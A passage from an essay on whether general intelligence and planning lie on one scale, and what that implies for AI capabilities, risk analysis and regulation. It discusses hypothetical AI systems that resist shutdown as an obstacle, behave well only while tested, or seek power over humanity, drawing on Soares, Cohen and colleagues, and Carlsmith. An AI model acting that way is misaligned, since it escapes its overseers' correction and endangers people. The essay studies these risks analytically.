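The two tasks may not measure self-control. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, doubts that they tell us how it evolved, and Kabadayi and colleagues agree with him that the tasks only require an animal to hold back a movement. Giving up a small reward now for a larger one later is harder and more relevant to planning. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* counts parrots among the best animals at this kind of waiting, yet the parrots in the 2014 study didn't rank in the top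 ten on the cylinder task. Dunbar and Shultz found few significant correlations between tasks used to measure self-control, but their comparisons covered only four to seven species. Across the 23 species tested on both of MacLean and colleagues' tasks, the correlation was moderate, at 0.53.

### Sixty entities in order

Experts can rank things that could never take the same test. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked colleagues to list organisms, well-known people, organisations and AI models, 60 in all. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well something's behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals. All the participants had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

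Sohl-Dickstein wanted to test a common assumption in arguments about AI risk, that a more intelligent system will pursue its goals more consistently. But among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the raters judged the more intelligent ones to be less coherent. They also judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood that question in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot study of subjective opinions from a small group with similar backgrounds. He also suggested that intelligent creatures might seem incoherent only because people find their goals harder to understand. Researchers have since measured incoherence in AI models directly. At least one rater placed every organisation above every individual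 person, reasoning that organisations are made of people.

Even if the raters agreed perfectly, their rankings wouldn't show a gap, because they only put the 60 entities in order. Each entity was one place from the next, whether the two were nearly equal or hugely different. Adding ten more apes to the list would have moved people further from dogs in the ranking.

Sohl-Dickstein suggested asking people to compare two entities at a time and turning the answers into ratings like those in chess. This would make it easier to add new entities, but the distances between ratings would show how much people agree on the order. If everyone thinks that a dog is cleverer than a worm and that a person is cleverer than a dog, the answers can't show which difference is larger.

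### How far a system's goals reach

The biologist Michael Levin wants to compare minds on a scale with physical units. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019) defines a system's "cognitive light cone" as the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to influence. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) clarifies that these distances refer to the size of the system's goals, not how far it can sense. So although a desert ant steers by the sun, the sun's distance doesn't extend the ant's light cone.

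A tick has a very small cone, because it responds to what is right next to it and remembers little. A dog remembers much more, but Levin thinks it can't care about what will happen two weeks from now or several miles away. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) contrasts a bacterium, which tracks the sugar around it, with a person who works to stabilise world food prices over the next century. Levin believes some evolutionary innovations enlarged these boundaries in "inflationary leaps", so his proposal allows for gaps.

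Levin calls the measure semi-quantitative and says minds don't form a simple line. Suppose one animal pursues goals within a kilometre over a year, and another within a thousand kilometres over a day. Which animal has the larger goals depends on how many kilometres count as equal to a day, and nothing in biology settles that.

His measure also covers much more than planning. He counts any state that a feedback system works to maintain as a goal, including the healthy organs that cells maintain for decades. By this measure, a human kidney's goals extend over a longer time than a dog's. This makes sense for measuring goal-directed behaviour, but not planning, because a kidney doesn't compare possible futures.

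*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin and Hochberg co-wrote, replaces the line with three maps. On one of them, artificial systems cluster where computation is complex but agency (roughly, how much a system's own choices matter to its survival) is low. Large parts of the maps are empty, but according to the paper, positions on its map of brainless systems are only relative, so the width of an empty region there has no exact meaning. Empty regions can also fill up. For example, systems that combine people with highly capable AI in rich conversation hardly existed before language models.

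### Order without distance

Stretching a scale can create or remove a gap without changing the order of anything on it. Imagine five animals that play a game with three choices at every move:

| Animal | Moves it looks ahead | Sequences it examines | Test puzzles it solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3% |
| B | 2 | 9 | 6% |
| C | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| D | 4 | 81 | 90% |
| E | 5 | 243 | 94% |

All three measures put the animals in the same order. The animals are evenly spaced when measured in moves, but E is far ahead of the rest when measured in sequences. The test scores have a large gap between C and D because most of the puzzles require looking four moves ahead. If most required looking two moves ahead, the gap would be between A and B.

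In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued that measurements of AI have the same problem. To say that progress is speeding up, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, we need a scale on which every point is the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability.

For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index uses an S-shaped curve to convert benchmark scores into points. Raising a score from 27% to 50% on a typical benchmark counts as one unit of progress, and raising it from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves would fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Lewis doesn't think this changes the overall picture much. He is more concerned that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the day. Progress on the index sped up in 2024, around the time many new reasoning benchmarks appeared. These separate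 models more sharply than older benchmarks do, so they may account for part of the acceleration, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

The choice of scale can also make one advance look enormous. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was only slightly more than one doubling of METR's time horizon, but it would be larger than all previous progress in AI if hours on that horizon measured capability directly.

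People can sometimes compare differences without having units for them. Lewis points out that the United States clearly differs more from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. Similarly, few people would deny that planning ability differs more between humans and chimpanzees than between chimpanzees and bonobos. But even if we agree that one difference is larger, it could reflect either a sharp threshold or more of the same gradual change.

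### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had. Versions of GPT-3, for instance, could barely do three-digit addition until they reached about 13 billion parameters. This worried people, because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps usually came from the scoring. In one large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps involved one of two all-or-nothing measures, such as whether the whole answer was exactly right. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly. All-or-nothing scoring has the same effect in the Tower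 of Hanoi, where a steady rate of small errors can look like a collapse.

Partial credit isn't always the better measure, though. A bank that transfers £900 instead of £100 gets only one digit wrong, but the customer loses £800. If someone needs the whole answer to be right, a jump in correct answers is a real threshold in results, even if accuracy on each digit improved smoothly.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

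A sudden change in results can also follow a gradual change inside a network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network learning a type of addition in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. It first memorised the sums it had practised, and much later it quite suddenly began to get new ones right. The researchers worked out the network's method and found that the method had been developing well before the jump. Ruthenis expects the reverse, that the mechanism will change suddenly and the results will show it only later.

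### Whether there is a single line at all

If intelligence isn't one quantity, better units wouldn't help us rank animals, people and machines on one scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They see no principled way to weight the huge number of possible goals and environments. For any formula that gives a system a score of 3.56, an equally plausible formula will give it a very different score.

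In the comparison of children and apes, the ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted. Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeeded 23% of the time at using a stick to reach a reward and 86% of the time at learning from a demonstration. Chimpanzees scored 74% and 10%. If the two tasks count equally, the children lead by 54.5% to 42%. If using the stick counts twice as much, the chimpanzees lead by about 53% to 44%.

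Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", better than people at some things and worse at others that seem easy. They don't expect its abilities to match a typical human's at any stage, and they reject the idea that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but they argue that this alone doesn't show a lack of general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. A high IQ score also doesn't show that an AI system has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

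The best argument for a single scale is that abilities often go together. People who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on others, so their scores show a general factor. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave mice five learning tasks and found that a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in their performance. MacLean and colleagues report that primate species that did better on self-control tests also tended to score higher on a general factor that other researchers had derived from reports of behaviour such as tool use, innovation and deception. AI models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. When abilities are linked this closely, a ranking depends less on how much weight each one gets.

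I think this reply works within a group but not between groups. According to Lewis, the line that best summarises differences between people correlates poorly with the one that best summarises differences between language models. He imagines a bat scientist who finds human vision astonishing and human echolocation atrocious. A general factor also doesn't prove a single underlying ability. AI benchmark scores could rise together because developers add computing power and improve the training data for many tasks at once.

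### What can still have a threshold

A threshold in mechanism doesn't need a common scale, because it depends on whether a system has a particular component. Researchers can look for such a component directly, as they did in the Sokoban networks. The frontal pole proposal is also testable. Birds have no frontal pole, so it would be evidence against the proposal if they reliably passed a fair version of the A-not-B task.

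A particular task can have a threshold in results if the ability and the result each have their own units, such as junctions and minutes in the closed bridge example. The claim that a small increase in intelligence generally produces enormous results is much harder to defend, because nobody can say what counts as small. Yudkowsky's estimate that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" has the same problem, since brain tech has no unit in which to measure a percentage.

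Any ranking has gaps between neighbours, and their width depends on the scale. A gap means more when someone can name what is missing from it, such as players who look between four and seven moves ahead, or *Homo erectus*. A gap in general intelligence as a whole can't be measured this way.

One system outranks another, however much each ability counts, if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. A new AI model may come close to outranking a much older one in this way. People don't outrank even the desert ant, because few people could wander for a kilometre through featureless sand and then walk straight home.

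## What each answer implies for the range of AI capabilities

What developers and governments should expect from future AI systems depends partly on whether general intelligence has a threshold. If it does, systems should be either limited tools or fully general, with little in between. If planning ability varies by degree, there should be a wide range of systems, including very capable ones that plan only a short way ahead. If abilities develop separately, one system could be far better than people at some things and worse at others.

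### The human range as a narrow band

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the low end of a long line of intelligence, with the last two close together. He puts those two close together because they have the same brain parts and differ by a few genetic tweaks at most, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both far more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this picture to AI in a talk quoted by CSER, a research centre in Cambridge. He expected AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot, and only moments more to pass the cleverest people alive.

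*How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* argues that the width of the human range determines how long people will have between AI that is useful enough to affect the economy and AI that is capable enough to threaten human survival. If the range is narrow, developers will have few chances to find and correct faults in weaker systems.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, concludes in *The range of human intelligence* that the range is wide. It also looked up how long machines took to cross the human range in particular skills. The first complete chess program played like a beginner in 1957, but no program was rated above the best human until 2006 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). Go took more than 30 years (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), and draughts took about 38 (AI Impacts, *Time for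 AI to cross the human range in English draughts*). AI Impacts also lists faster cases. The computer game StarCraft took about 20 years from beginner to high professional level, and labelling photographs took three years from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

The chess ratings don't show a jump at the human level either. They rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, or 43 points a year, and then to 3,558 by 2020, or 47 points a year. The 1957 figure comes from a book that gives no source, and ratings for people and programs aren't exactly comparable. Still, Bostrom seems to have been right that machines wouldn't stop at the human level and wrong about how quickly they would pass through it.

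Chess programs may have improved slowly partly because of how they searched. A commenter on Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that early chess programs examined nearly every sequence of moves, so exponential growth in computing power produced only a steady increase in planning depth. AlphaGo ignored most bad moves, and progress through the top of the human range was much faster in Go. As of September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

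The data are also limited because most of the well-documented cases are board games, and because the number of years depends on how many people worked on the problem as well as on how hard it was. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent attempt to collect similar figures, found that researchers test some programs only against experts, which makes it hard to tell when those programs passed beginners.

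Yudkowsky could also be right about brains but wrong about the consequence he expected. AI Impacts suggests that harmful mutations make people differ widely in ability even though their brains share a design. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. Similarly, knowing that Einstein's brain is much like anyone else's doesn't help much in predicting how long engineers will need to get AI from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's.

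Recent progress has been much faster than in chess. In 2020 only the largest versions of GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers. Five years later AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and in November 2026 Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This took about six years, far less than the 49 years in chess but far more than a few moments. In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. He added that the crossing still took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village-idiot level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1.

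Some defenders of the narrow band reply that language models are a special case. These models learn from human writing, and the internet contains far more ordinary writing than work of genius, so their progress may slow near the average person's level. A system with a truly general planner might not slow there. But developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which doesn't need examples of genius to copy, and time horizons have grown quickly without a visible jump. The defence may still be correct, but it now applies only to systems that nobody has seen.

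### Very capable systems that plan only briefly

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services instead of a few general agents. Each service would do a particular kind of task with limited time and resources, deliver the result and stop. A translation service could be better than any human translator without planning anything beyond the text it was given.

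Drexler thinks such services could also automate AI research. One service could propose new designs, another could train them and a third could test them, so AI would improve faster and faster without any single system rewriting itself. Together the services could do any task, because they could develop a new service whenever one was missing. The collection as a whole would then be generally intelligent, and no part would need Ruthenis's universal planner.

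The chess network that plays very well without search shows that a system can be strong without looking far ahead. But much of its skill came from a program that did search, so a service that never looks far ahead may still depend on a person or another system that did so during its development.

The main objection is that competition rewards systems that plan further and act on their own. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that an AI that only gives advice will lose to one that acts, because waiting for people is slow. He added that agents can learn better, since they can choose which experiments to run and how to use their computing power.

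How much this matters depends on how often people have to step in. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each step takes a service ten minutes, and a person spends an hour checking each result. The project takes about 117 hours, while a competitor that skips the checks finishes in about 17. If each step takes eight hours, the times are 900 and 800 hours, so the checks make little difference. Drexler similarly accepts that machines will take over fast, detailed decisions, but expects people to keep the strategic ones, because choosing between plans that a service has drawn up adds little delay.

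I find this convincing for a company's yearly strategy but less so for a cyberattack, where a competitor may act within minutes. Agents that can handle longer tasks also save people work even when speed doesn't matter, and companies are clearly trying to make them. Yet like Drexler's services, most of these agents still take a task from a person and stop when it is done.

AI services that each plan only a short way ahead can also combine into a system that plans far ahead. People look only a few steps ahead at any moment, yet they pursue decade-long goals with the help of calendars, written plans and medical schools. A chain of AI services could do the same if one wrote a plan, others carried out the steps and another revised it. Limiting how far ahead each service plans therefore doesn't limit how far ahead the chain can plan, unless someone also controls how the services pass work to one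 another.

### Strong in some ways, weak in others

Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which surpass people in some areas and fall well short in others. Schneider warns that anyone who expects AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard, because the humanlike stage may never come.

Scott Alexander considered a similar explanation on his blog, Slate Star Codex, for why machines seem to spend so long in the human range. Self-driving cars react faster than people and don't get lost, but they cope badly with ice or animals on the road, so on average they look like mediocre drivers. He still found it surprising that strengths and weaknesses so often averaged out within the human range. This may partly be a selection effect, as one of his readers suggested. People only hold contests between humans and machines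 where both have a chance, so nobody organises one in compiling spreadsheets.

Today's systems fit this picture best. In the same autumn that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's agents were still far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models. If this continues, AI won't pass the human level on a single date, and safety will depend on the order in which particular abilities arrive. A system that is excellent at finding security flaws but can't keep a project going for a week poses a different danger from one that can run a company but can't write an exploit.

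### Whether long tasks require wanting something

An AI that could plan for months might also pursue goals of its own. Nate Soares, one of the pessimists Ruthenis named, argued in 2023 that succeeding at long tasks is nearly the same thing as behaving as if one wants things. Long tasks in the real world keep running into unexpected obstacles, and an agent that switched to something else at each one would rarely finish. An agent that reliably finishes must keep returning to its target and finding new ways to reach it. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", whatever happens inside the machine.

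He admits that the point is almost a tautology and that this sort of wanting comes in degrees. By his definition, a desert ant wants to get home if it walks there from wherever it is. His second claim, that the AI's target needn't be the one its developers intended, is more worrying, though he says he offers even less support for it. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people came to want good meals and friends who admired them, and later invented birth control. If an AI learns to get around obstacles while pursuing the wrong target, it may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

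Soares's first claim doesn't establish how far a system's goals extend beyond its task. A builder fitting a kitchen will work around a late delivery and a crooked wall, then go home when the kitchen is finished. She doesn't try to fit kitchens everywhere or stop the customer from cancelling. An AI could be just as persistent within a task and have no goal beyond it. Whether training produces such systems is an open question.

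### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a related question about failure. When AI does something its developers didn't intend, does it make the same mistake every time, as a system with the wrong goal might, or a different one each time? They ran models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini at least 30 times on each task and split the errors into two parts:

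Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ between runs. The researchers call variance divided by error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The results for programming tasks record which of a set of checks the model's code passed. If a model passes one check a fraction p of the time, its error on that check is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Variance divided by error is therefore p.

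| Runs passed, out of 30 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

On a single check, a more reliable model automatically gets a higher incoherence score. Over many checks, the score is the average pass rate, weighted toward the checks the model fails more often.

The most consistent finding was that errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this. Even among attempts at the same question, longer ones had similar accuracy but substantially more incoherent errors. In an extreme example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every run when asked about being disconnected.

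The effect of model size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the errors of larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence tended to rise with size, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

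Hägele and colleagues therefore suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a hidden goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Averaging several answers makes errors less incoherent, because the average of 32 answers has 1/32 the variance of a single answer. But an agent can't use this method for irreversible actions.

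*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with tiny errors could score as highly incoherent and still pursue a dangerous goal very effectively, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The critique adds that in most of the experiments, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. In the Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

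The critique also objects that a consistent error can come from a lack of ability instead of a wrong goal. In METR's repeated runs, for example, GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of tasks near its time horizon. The measure would count those failures as entirely systematic, although a missing skill is the more likely cause.

One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. I think the result about longer attempts still holds, because the comparison within each question keeps accuracy nearly constant. But it describes only failures, while Soares's argument is about agents that succeed. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers train a system towards a badly chosen goal, the resulting bias could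 dominate once the other errors are small.

In the discussion under the critique, one commenter asked how agents could be getting less coherent while companies compete to make them stay on task for longer. Another replied that "coherence" can mean either how much a system can bring together for a single purpose, or how well its parts work together compared with how well they could. Google is less coherent in the second sense than when it had ten employees, though far more capable. The second commenter doubted that a person's projects add up to one grand goal, but still thought AI very dangerous, because a much more capable system with opinions of its own can displace people even without such a goal.

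### Planning in risk analysis and law

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made planning part of the definition of dangerous AI in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He is concerned with systems that have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or research. These systems also engage in agentic planning, meaning they use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Finally, they have strategic awareness, meaning those models represent fairly accurately what the systems could gain by having power over people.

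Carlsmith then estimated the probability of six steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. He gave 65% to such systems becoming feasible by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. He gave another 65% to some of the systems seeking power in harmful ways, 40% to this disempowering nearly all of humanity, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe:

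0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

If planning has no natural cut-off, the argument still works for clear cases, but the individual numbers become harder to interpret. Someone who counts an agent that plans one repair at a time as a planner should give the first step a higher probability and the later steps lower ones, because many of the systems she counts can't plan well enough to take power. Two people could therefore agree about every future system and still disagree about most of the six numbers, because they draw the line for planning in different places.

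Another difficulty is that a system may acquire the three properties at different times. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about politics and war, so they may understand why power is useful long before they can carry out a plan to get it. A developer who looks for all three properties at once could overlook a system that has two and is quickly acquiring the third. The definition is therefore more useful as a list of properties to measure separately.

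A law needs a definite threshold more than a risk estimate does. In April 2024 Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed in *Science* that governments regulate "long-term planning agents" as a class. They mean systems that prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time. They worry that nobody can test a sufficiently capable agent both safely and informatively. The agent might recognise the test and behave well until it ends, and a test that gives the agent a real chance to do harm is dangerous. They therefore want to prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents and to control the resources needed to build them.

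This argument doesn't require a natural cut-off in planning. Speed limits are useful even though nothing special happens at 70 miles an hour. But regulators would have to define "long", and measured time horizons would be a poor basis for the definition. At the recent rate of growth, the uncertainty in METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to more than a year of progress, so a model could be far past a legal limit before anyone could prove it.

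The period over which developers reward an agent during training is easier to check, because they choose it. But an agent rewarded after a year might look only one step ahead, as the visitor in the ten rooms could, while one trained on day-long tasks might learn to plan for longer. A company could also stay below any limit by linking several short-range planners together. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to the company's whole system, including its written plans and stored memory, as well as each model in it.
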